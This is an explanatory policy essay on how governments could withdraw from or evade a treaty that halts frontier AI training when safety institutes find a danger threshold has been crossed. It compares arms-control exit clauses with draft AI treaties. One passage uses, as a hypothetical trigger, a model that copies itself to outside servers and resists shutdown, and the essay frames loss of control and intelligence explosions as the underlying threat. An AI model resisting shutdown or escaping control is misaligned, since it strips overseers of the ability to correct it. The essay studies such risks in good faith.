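# Withdrawal and reneging under a treaty that halts AI development when a danger threshold is reached

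## What is a conditional AI halt, and in what ways could a state stop obeying it?

A conditional AI halt is a duty, in a treaty between states, to stop specified AI training once somebody has found an agreed sign of danger. Until then, the signatories can go on developing AI. The finding or event that brings the duty into effect is the trigger, and activation is the moment the halt becomes binding. As of December 2026 no such treaty is in force, though researchers have proposed one in some detail. The worry is that a government makes the promise when keeping it would require almost no sacrifice, but has to act on it when the sacrifice may be large.

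The training in question is frontier training, which means building the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a handful of companies can afford it. It takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Most treaty proposals use this count to decide which models to regulate, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) give two reasons in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable, a regularity researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can be more dangerous. Compute also comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect, count and withhold it. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. Treaty proposals mostly set lower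 thresholds, one of them as low as 10²¹.

The main danger here is loss of control, meaning people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and some think it could end in human extinction. Superintelligence is AI that far outdoes the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. (The US government now also uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general because President Trump dislikes the older term, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).) One possible route to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors, which build better ones again, faster than people can follow.

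### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The best-known proposal for a conditional halt comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that first proposed it in *Time* magazine in 2024. Scholefield, Martin and Barten, two of them from the Observatory, developed it further in a March 2025 paper.

The parties would be states, and Scholefield and colleagues write that they would have to include the United States and China for the treaty to be effective. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and government as well as private projects. Unlike several rival proposals, it would not exempt an international research laboratory.

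AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would declare the danger. They would choose the compute threshold above which oversight begins and revise it as methods improve. A developer above the threshold would have to open its model to evaluations at intervals during training. The evaluators would have more access than an ordinary user, and the deepest level of access would include the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The developer carries much of the burden of proof, since the institutes "should be convinced" that the model poses no unacceptable risk. They could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. The precedent is nuclear regulation, where the US regulator's goal is less than one case of core damage in ten thousand years of reactor operation.

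If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the states must make sure that development of that model pauses. Read literally, the provision stops only one model, and a developer could presumably start on another. The Observatory's summary is broader, describing a proposal "to pause AI" when the risks become unacceptable. A real treaty would have to specify which kind of pause it requires, because pausing one company's model and pausing a whole industry are very different things to ask of a government. It would also have to specify how a halt ends, since the provisions that Scholefield and colleagues list contain no restart condition and no terms for withdrawal.

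It is also a little unclear who has the authority to halt development. The paper's summary gives the network of institutes authority to pause it, but the detailed provisions leave "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement with the states. The institutes are national, and Scholefield and colleagues expect that each may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept, for example, an American institute's results on American models. China had no official institute in early 2025, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that between them did similar work.

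Other proposals would halt AI development immediately. Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, for example, would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP whether or not anyone had found a danger. A state that joins such a treaty gives up some AI development from the day it takes effect, while a state that joins a conditional treaty does so later or never.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

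None of the main initiatives now before governments contains either kind of halt. The first legally binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Britain has the most ambitious plan. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham warned on 30 November that AI may be nearing the point where it improves itself with little or no human involvement. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good ends and stay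 out of the wrong hands. Stepping in is the closest of these to a halt, but the list sets no threshold for it and does not require states to stop anything. Also on 30 November, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

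Even this modest agreement may be hard to reach. It needs the United States and China to take part, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out. In September, a White House official said the US would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports. As of 4 December, the obstacles still included American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable, according to Politico reporting cited in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026).

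In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government has explained publicly who would run the channel or what either side would have to do after a warning. The arrangement is at best half of a conditional halt, because it provides a way to report danger but no duty to act on the report. The "Superintelligence Accord" of the same month, which Silva (2026) describes in *Superintelligence Accord* as a one-page voluntary pledge, is even further from a conditional halt. President Trump and six technology executives signed it, and no other state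 is a party.

### Why activation is the test

Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the trigger will ever occur, and that a halt would cost its economy $500 billion. When it signs, the expected cost is $50 billion, at some unknown future date and quite possibly in someone else's term of office. When the halt is activated, the cost is $500 billion and immediate. A government that signed in good faith could then find that it no longer wants to comply, even though the treaty hasn't changed.

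The capabilities that trigger a halt would also tend to be ones that governments want. Scholefield and colleagues cite a list of capabilities that experts associate with loss of control, which includes offensive hacking, persuasion, and general research and development, including AI research. A model found too dangerous to continue may well be the most valuable model in the country. A reader commenting on the Existential Risk Observatory's announcement made the more general point that leading states are reluctant to give up an advantage, and compared the problem to the difficulty of getting large economies and polluters to accept meaningful carbon measures.

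A conditional halt also gives its parties little chance to learn beforehand whether the others would stop when required. Under a treaty that requires states to destroy missiles, each side can watch the other do it from early on. Under a conditional halt, audits and reporting duties would run from the beginning, and states could learn something about a partner from its record on them. They would learn much less about whether that partner would stop a valuable training run, because no state would have had to do so yet.

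Activating the halt places a burden on states, but it also gives them evidence of the danger. A government that believes the model might escape its control has its own reason to stop, with or without a treaty, so its incentive to comply rises along with the burden. Scholefield and colleagues concede that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. A March report by Chatham House (2026) goes further, calling coordination on AI "close to impossible" at present, with the US and China putting national advantage first. It urges states to prepare for what they could agree after a crisis.

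How reassuring this is depends on the trigger. A widely reported disaster would persuade almost anyone. But under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the trigger is a technical judgement by a safety institute, ideally made before any disaster, so a head of government who doesn't want to believe it will have room to doubt it. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, wants tests that would leave no room for doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether AI lets non-experts make a bioweapon. An equally clear test for loss of control seems much harder to design.

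### Six ways of not obeying

A government that wants to keep training AI after the halt is activated can do so in several ways, which differ in legality and in what other states can see.

| Route | AI example | Can others see it? | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful withdrawal | A state announces that it is leaving, waits out the notice period and restarts training | Yes | Yes, if it follows the exit terms |
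| Suspension | A state remains a party but declares that it will ignore the halt until its rival admits inspectors | Yes | Sometimes |
| Open breach | A state remains a party, offers no legal ground and lets its biggest laboratory resume | Yes | No |
| Secret breach | A military agency finishes the forbidden model in an undeclared data centre | Only if they detect it | No |
| Denying the trigger | A safety institute finds a model too dangerous; its government calls the tests flawed and training continues | They see the denial, but not whether it is honest | Depends on the treaty's wording and on good faith |
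| Letting the treaty lapse | A ten-year treaty runs out during the halt and the parties do not renew it | Yes | Yes |

Reneging means any failure to keep the promise once it binds, whether by withdrawal, suspension, open breach or secret breach. Lawful withdrawal is included, although it breaks no rule, because training still restarts, which the halt is meant to prevent. A state can reach the same result by denying that the trigger was met, and so claiming that the promise never began to bind, or by letting the treaty lapse, and so claiming that the promise no longer exists.

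Withdrawal is a state's formal exit from a treaty under the treaty's terms. Arms control treaties commonly allow it after a notice period. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state cannot assume that general treaty law gives it a right to leave. A state that suspends its obligations remains a party to the treaty, and whether the suspension is lawful depends on whether the treaty allows it, the other parties consent, or another party has seriously breached the treaty.

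Whether a state can breach the halt secretly depends on how well others can monitor it. Scholefield and colleagues rank verification methods by feasibility, with customs records and financial intelligence the easiest, followed by remote sensing of data centres, inspections, and devices in the chips. The easier methods mostly show where chips and electricity go, and reveal far less about what the chips are doing. In satellite images, a large data centre serving an existing model to customers looks much like one training a prohibited successor. Devices that could report on the computation itself still need research.

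Denying that the trigger has been met is probably the most tempting first move, because a state risks so little by it. International law requires states to perform treaties in good faith, so a dishonest denial would be a breach, but the dishonesty would be hard to prove. The science of evaluations is immature, and small changes to a test's prompts can change the result substantially. According to Righetti, a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is likely to be safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A government could sincerely make that second point about almost any alarming result. It might also avoid having a result to dispute by pressing its own institute to postpone the evaluation.

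A halt can also lapse gradually if its compute threshold isn't updated. As training methods become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to restrict. Some researchers want the threshold revised as often as every couple of months, and one draft treaty would have its parties review it at least once a year. A state that blocked revisions for long enough could train dangerous models below the threshold while remaining a party in good standing.

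## What do withdrawal clauses in arms treaties allow?

Most major arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. These treaties use nearly the same wording for this "extraordinary-events clause", and negotiators of a conditional halt would probably start from it.

The best-known withdrawal clause is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

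### Article X, phrase by phrase

A party may withdraw "if it decides" that the conditions are met, which makes the departing state the judge of its own case. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) quotes a 1972 passage in which the lawyer Abram Chayes noted that the state alone decides whether the events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty, and whether they endanger the state. The duty of good faith still applies, so a government that invented the events would be abusing the clause. But Article X doesn't empower a court to check the state's claims, and the other parties get no vote.

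The events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". For the NPT, that means nuclear weapons, and presumably also civilian nuclear power and its inspection. This requirement would cover a neighbour's nuclear weapon but not a dispute over fishing rights.

The events that justify withdrawal must also "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. On a strict reading, the tense means the danger must already exist, so a forecast is not enough. "Supreme" suggests national survival or something close to it, and a large economic loss would be hard to include. A government that wanted to leave would read both requirements more loosely, which the clause allows.

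A withdrawing state must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months ahead. The notice must describe the events that the state "regards as having jeopardized" its interests, so this requirement too rests on the state's own judgment. The Council can discuss the withdrawal and use its powers under the UN Charter, but Article X gives it no veto. The state remains bound until the three months are up, and *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that it stays responsible afterwards for any breach it committed in that time. Only North Korea has invoked the article.

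### From the test ban to the nuclear ban

The "extraordinary events" formula goes back to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An Anglo-American draft of 1962 had listed particular grounds for leaving, including a nuclear explosion by a country outside the treaty. The final Article IV replaced the list with that phrase and left the judgement to each party. A withdrawing party only had to give the other parties three months' notice. The NPT's drafters added requirements to give reasons and to notify the Security Council.

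Later negotiators kept the core of the sentence but changed the text around it. They did this in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and in START and New START, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

| Treaty and article | Duration | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968), X | 25 years, then indefinite by a decision of 1995 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Statement of events to all parties and the Security Council |
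| ABM Treaty (1972), XV | Unlimited | Extraordinary events | 6 months | Statement of events to the other party |
| START (1991), XVII | 15 years, extendable by 5 years at a time | Extraordinary events | 6 months | Statement of events to the other party |
| New START (2010), XIV | 10 years, extendable by up to 5 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Statement of events to the other party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), XVI | Unlimited | Extraordinary events | 90 days | Statement of events to all parties, the treaty's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council |
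| Ottawa landmine convention (1997), 20 | Unlimited | None required | 6 months | Full explanation of reasons; exit cannot take effect during armed conflict |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), 17 | Unlimited | Extraordinary events | 12 months | Statement of events to the depositary; exit cannot take effect during armed conflict |

(A depositary is the government or official that keeps a treaty's records.)

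Arms treaties are unusual in requiring a state to give reasons for withdrawing. Most treaty withdrawal letters, according to Helfer's 2012 chapter, are two or three stock paragraphs naming the treaty and a date. Several arms treaties, though, require less notice than the six or twelve months most common in treaties across all subjects.

The landmine and nuclear prohibition treaties also delay withdrawal during armed conflict. A party to the Ottawa convention can normally leave six months after giving notice, but if it is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months run out, it remains bound until the conflict ends. The nuclear prohibition treaty has the same rule with a twelve-month notice period. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 contain an earlier version of this rule. A state that renounces them while at war stays bound until peace is concluded and protected persons have been released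 and repatriated.

Governments most want landmines in wartime, so a ban they could leave just before a war would be worth little. The landmine treaty therefore keeps a withdrawal from taking effect while the withdrawing state is at war. A conditional AI halt has the same weakness when it is activated, and its drafters could similarly provide that no withdrawal takes effect while a halt is in force. However, wars usually end, whereas a halt with no restart condition might not, so a state could be locked in permanently. A government that expects a halt could also still avoid it by withdrawing early enough.

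### Where the treaty has no clause

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no withdrawal terms. If states signed a treaty like it, withdrawal would fall under the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties begin, operate and end.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars a state from leaving unilaterally unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. A treaty whose drafters forgot to include a withdrawal clause could therefore be harder to leave than one that copied the NPT's Article X.

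How strict is uncertain, because Article 56 was a compromise. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice, who was preparing the rules for the UN's International Law Commission, wanted a general presumption against exit. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, preferred to sort treaties by type. Waldock's draft of 1963 allowed withdrawal from trade agreements and alliances but put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. The Convention adopted neither scheme, and Helfer reports that scholars still argue about which treaties carry an implied right to leave. An AI halt looks more like disarmament than like trade, so the case for an implied right seems weak.­­­

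Two complications matter for an AI treaty. First, the United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, so Article 56 binds the country only if it has become customary law, which Helfer treats as an open question. Second, governments sometimes leave organisations whose founding treaties have no exit clause, as Indonesia did with the United Nations in 1965 and the Soviet Union and its allies did with the World Health Organization around the 1950s. They returned within a few years and accepted the pretence that they had only stopped taking part.

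Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. The state must not have caused the change by its own breach, and it cannot use this argument to leave a treaty that sets a boundary. Helfer's 2005 article quotes the scholar Detlev Vagts, who found no court case in which the argument had succeeded. The narrow conditions are part of the reason, but Helfer thinks exit clauses are the larger part, because a state that can leave by sending a letter doesn't need to rely on a doubtful legal argument.

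The condition that the change was unforeseen is especially hard to meet for AI. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to abandon a treaty on building dams on the Danube. Hungary had relied partly on new environmental knowledge, but the court held that such developments were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had provisions for adapting to them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. That seems doubtful, because anyone negotiating such a treaty would have foreseen this possibility, and Finke's own proposal includes a withdrawal clause for it.

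### Why negotiators write in a way out

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments can't know how a treaty will turn out, and an easy way to leave makes joining less risky, so more states sign and they may accept deeper commitments. But a party can then leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Its partners know this and put less effort into complying themselves. Making exit very hard also causes problems, because some states will refuse to join and others may stay in and cheat.

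A state's expectations about its own power also affect what it will accept. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a country that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it agrees to make withdrawal difficult, and will often demand easier terms or a larger share of the benefits in return. In AI, both Washington and Beijing might expect to grow stronger.

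In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined a random sample of 142 treaties. Their study is the main evidence on how governments draft these clauses. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that 60 per cent of the treaties had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. So a security treaty without an exit clause would not be unusual, although nearly all the famous arms treaties have one. Most of the sampled treaties were between two states, which Helfer warns may have affected the figures.

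Koremenos and Nau also found that treaties with an enforcement problem, where each party is tempted to cheat while the others cooperate, tend to have longer notice periods. The likely reason is that long notice removes the advantage of surprise. Peacock et al. (2020) draw on the same idea in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* when they discuss long notice as a partial check on free-riding. Koremenos and Nau found that treaties with a commitment problem, where a government fears that it or its successors will later want to break the promise, tend to have longer waiting periods, which are the years after a treaty takes effect when no party may give notice. The Paris Agreement on climate change has a three-year waiting period followed by a one-year notice period.

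A conditional halt has both problems, and the second is severe. An ordinary waiting period would do little to solve it, because the period runs from the treaty's entry into force. The trigger might come ten years later, when every party would already be free to withdraw. To help, the waiting period would have to start when the halt is triggered.

Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, which is short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's data. Finke reasons that the leading members would need time to respond if a non-member acquired enough chips to match them, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no such outsider existed, Finke would have no withdrawal clause. But a notice period short enough for responding to an outsider also lets a member that simply wants to resume training leave just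 as quickly.

### Could a government cite the trigger itself?

If the treaty copied the withdrawal clause in Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state could cite the danger that triggered the halt as its reason to leave. For example, a safety institute might find that a model can copy itself to outside servers and resist being shut down, which would activate the halt. A week later, the government of the country that built the model could give notice of withdrawal and name the institute's finding as its "extraordinary event".

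On the wording of Article X alone, the state has a respectable case for withdrawing. The state itself judges whether the conditions are met. The finding plainly relates to the treaty's subject, and if the danger is as grave as the institute believes, supreme interests are at stake. Article X also does not require the event to be unforeseen, as Article 62 expressly does. A neighbour's atomic bomb is about the clearest ground for leaving the NPT, even though the treaty's drafters foresaw and feared that event.

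The contrary reading is that the trigger doesn't entitle a party to withdraw. The parties promised to stop if this event occurred, and if the same event also let them leave, they could escape the promise whenever it applied. That is hard to reconcile with interpreting the treaty in good faith. The NPT comparison is weaker than it looks, because a neighbour's bomb doesn't bring the NPT's duties into effect, whereas the trigger brings the duty to halt into effect. It is also hard to call an event extraordinary when the parties defined it in advance, agreed a test for it and set out what each of them would do next. And if the model threatens the country, stopping protects it, so a government that leaves is probably trying to escape the burdens the treaty was designed to impose, rather than the danger.

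The second reading is legally sounder, but it may not matter much. Under an Article X clause, nobody has the job of applying it, and a government can word its withdrawal statement to point to a rival instead of mentioning the trigger.

That claim would be strong if a country outside the treaty kept advancing its AI while the members had halted, a situation like the one the 1962 test-ban draft provided for. Members would also have good grounds to withdraw if they caught another member training in secret, although they might prefer to suspend their own duties and keep the treaty in force. The claim would be weak if a member complained that the halt freezes a rival's lead, because the parties knew when they signed that it would freeze somebody's lead. That complaint would be stronger if the evaluations revealed a far wider gap than anyone had thought.

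Drafters could settle part of this by declaring that neither the trigger nor the cost of a halt counts as an extraordinary event. A government could still leave before the trigger is met. Developers may see a dangerous capability coming months before an institute confirms it, and an NPT-style clause requires only three months' notice. Giving notice early also carries little risk, because the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice at any time before it takes effect. Drafters could adapt a rule from the landmine convention, which delays withdrawal if the state is at war when the notice period ends, even if it was at peace when it gave notice. If a halt treaty applied the same rule to its trigger and required twelve months' notice, as the nuclear prohibition treaty does, a government would have to foresee the trigger a full year ahead to get out in time.

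## What do the drafted AI agreements say about leaving?

Most of the draft agreements that would limit AI development let a state withdraw on the familiar ground of "extraordinary events". They differ on how long the state must wait and whether it may keep its AI chips. The rule on chips probably matters more than the waiting period, because a state that still has its chips can restart training on the day its withdrawal takes effect.

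The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is the only one of the main drafts that proposes a conditional halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a halt that would begin at once. MIRI is a nonprofit which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The agreement prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also start with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. Finke assumes a cap on training compute too, though better data and algorithms would let AI keep improving beneath it.

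| Draft | When the limits bind | Duration | Ground for leaving | Notice | The leaver's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues (Conditional AI Safety Treaty) | When safety institutes find an unacceptable risk | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No provision |
| Miotti and Wasil | At once | Not specified | Extraordinary events, with a statement of them | 6 months | No provision |
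| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | At once | Unlimited | Extraordinary events | 12 months | Surrendered or permanently disabled |
| Finke | At once | 5 years | Extraordinary events | 4 months | No provision |

Leaving poses much the same problem whether a treaty halts AI development immediately or only once a danger threshold is reached. One state wants to train a model that the treaty forbids, while the other parties have halted their own development and need to know how soon it could succeed. A conditional treaty could therefore use exit terms drafted for an immediate halt.

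A treaty that halts AI development at a danger threshold would probably need stronger terms than an immediate halt, because it would also attract governments unwilling to stop now. And because AI keeps advancing until the threshold is reached, a departing state may already own a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason not to wait. Once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, a treaty has to cover the use of models as well as their training, which takes more intrusive controls. They also doubt that anyone can predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related 2025 text on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against merely keeping open the option of a later shutdown.

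Even so, the MIRI agreement includes a small conditional halt. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors watching a permitted training run could pause it if its results alarmed them.

### What the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves out

Scholefield and colleagues include no withdrawal terms and set no duration for their agreement. They also propose no penalty for a state that leaves, or for one that stays but refuses to pause a model. They suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they give it no power to punish.

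The paper does discuss incentives, and considers trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising. But these are mostly reasons to join, and the paper doesn't include them in the provisions it recommends for the treaty. The Existential Risk Observatory's 2024 announcement, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, relies on self-interest, saying that once the most powerful countries have signed, they will want to verify each other's compliance and keep uncontrollable AI from appearing elsewhere. Readers who commented on the announcement asked how exactly the countries would do this, and whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there.

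These gaps are in an outline, so they don't imply that states may leave freely or that they may never leave.

Miotti and Wasil would require each party to regularly test an emergency plan for quickly stopping a dangerous training run. A conditional treaty could usefully copy this provision. The drills would show the other parties that a government is able to stop a run, but a government that passes every drill might still refuse to stop a valuable one.

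### MIRI's Article XV: a state may leave, but without its chips

Article XV of the MIRI draft begins with conventional treaty terms. The agreement has unlimited duration, and a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing party must give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run inspections and set technical standards. Unlike the NPT, the article doesn't require that party to describe the events.

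Unusually, during those 12 months the state must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. In particular, it must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory and place them under control that the agreement's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

"Large" here means having more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A departing state would therefore lose nearly all its serious AI hardware, including the data centres that members may keep using to run existing models. The loss of chipmaking equipment could be broader, because *If Anyone Builds It* defines an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre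 process or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones. Under that definition, a country with a large semiconductor industry would have to dismantle much of it to leave.

Scher and colleagues admit that these duties "go beyond what we readily find" in past withdrawal clauses. They want barriers to exit because if one state left to build superintelligence, others might follow. But they concede that barriers are hard to make work, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT. Scher has little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms, citing a lack of expertise, and expects governments to negotiate them at length.

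Supervising the removal would also be awkward, because the Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus. If the United States gave notice, Chinese officials would help oversee the removal or destruction of American chips. If the United States kept its seat until the 12 months ended, it could presumably veto any destination for them. Article XV has no rule about this. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website avoids some of the difficulty with a council of 15 states that mostly decides by majority, although either power seems less likely to accept being outvoted on such a matter.

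### What "Protective Actions" are

Article XV ends by providing that a state that has left can still face "Protective Actions" under Article XII. These are measures, up to and including military force, that any party may take to stop a party, a former party, a state that never joined, or a private group from developing superintelligence. The acting state needs credible evidence that the target is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits, or is about to start, but it judges that evidence itself.

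Except in an emergency, the acting state should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state may not use it to take territory or change a regime. The state must publish what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but since it works by consensus, it could hardly condemn the United States or China without that country's agreement.

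Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force anyway if they felt threatened enough, and that written rules make the deterrent clearer and abuse harder. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war, so Article XII's threat of force is least believable against the two countries whose withdrawal would do the most damage.

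Its legal basis is also uncertain. The article appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers dispute how far it permits a state to strike first. Parties could agree not to treat a strike as aggression, but a state that has withdrawn is no longer bound by that promise.

### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke's paper is mainly about how an agreement to limit AI should end. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would draw up "relaxation conditions", tests that, once met, would allow the parties to raise the compute cap in steps. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. Finke adapts the idea from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose parties agreed to do research first and left binding cuts until later. The AI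 agreement would instead impose limits before the conditions for lifting them had been worked out.

If the parties can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. This seems to give a state that wants to resume training another way out. It could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and let the agreement expire, without claiming an extraordinary event. In a variation Finke mentions, moving to the next phase would need the consent of only a chosen subset of parties, so only those states could do this.

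Before the five years are up, a party could withdraw on four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider started building a data centre big enough to match them. Finke assumes that the cap is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, and bases the notice period on how long such a data centre takes to build. The fastest construction completed so far took four months. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier facility (one drawing about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces) would take 12 months.

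The reasoning can be written as a simple inequality. Let B be the outsider's construction time, D the delay before members notice and give notice, and N the notice period. Members are free by the time the data centre opens if

N + D ≤ B.

If the outsider needs four months to build its site (B) and members discover it immediately, the notice period (N) can be at most four months. If they take a month to discover it, a four-month notice period ends a month after the site is finished, though members have some slack because the outsider must still train its model. Using the 12-month figure for B would allow a notice period as long as MIRI's. Finke uses the more cautious four-month figure and warns that construction could be even faster if the cap covered smaller facilities. The calculation also assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's acquisition of chips. If they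 could, the case for such a short notice period would be much weaker.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if there were no such outsider, citing the controversial withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The naval treaty is weak support for this, because by Finke's own account any party could end it on two years' notice, without giving a reason, after a minimum term of about 14 years, and Japan eventually gave that notice. The example instead suggests a fixed period with no exit, which is close to a five-year agreement without a withdrawal clause.

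In a conditional halt, that fixed period, like a waiting period, would have to start at activation.

### How the notice periods compare with a rival's lead

The notice period must not be too long in Finke's scenario, because the departing state has a good reason to leave. In MIRI's scenario, the departing state is the danger, and the notice period must be long enough for the other states to take away its chips.

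How much either period achieves depends on how close the competitors are. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The table below uses a seven-month lead. It assumes that everyone trains at their pre-halt pace and that a departing state keeps its chips, which Article XV would forbid. The last row supposes a six-week intelligence explosion, which is faster than the "months or a few years" that Scher and colleagues describe.

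| Scenario | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| The leading state gives notice and obeys until release, while a rival 7 months behind keeps training | The leader is released with 3 months of its lead left | The rival draws level 5 months before the leader's release |
| A state 7 months behind gives notice, obeys until release and then trains | It reaches the frozen frontier 11 months after giving notice | It reaches the frontier after 19 months |
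| A state 7 months behind gives notice and starts training illegally the same day | It draws level 3 months after its release | It draws level 5 months before its release |
| The leading state gives notice, obeys until release and then has a six-week intelligence explosion | The explosion ends about 5½ months after notice | The explosion ends about 13½ months after notice |

If a close rival is training AI outside the treaty or in secret, an honest state that has to wait out a twelve-month notice period would lose its lead and fall behind. A four-month period would preserve part of the lead, but would give the remaining parties much less time to respond to a state that simply wants to get ahead. Since no single period suits both cases, a treaty could set a long one by default and shorten it when inspectors confirm that an outsider has begun building. However, someone would have to make that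 finding quickly, and a state in a hurry would press for it.

A fast intelligence explosion makes the notice period more important and easier to undermine. A state that is seven months behind can normally hope to catch up, but if the leading state could get from today's frontier to superintelligence in six weeks, the follower would still be more than five months short of today's frontier when the leader finished. Nearly all the useful warning would come from the notice period, and that warning would be lost if the leader began training on the day it gave notice. Even a state that waited could use the time to assemble staff, electricity and data. Its restart would also be quicker because of the unused chips and known methods that pile up during a halt (the compute overhang).

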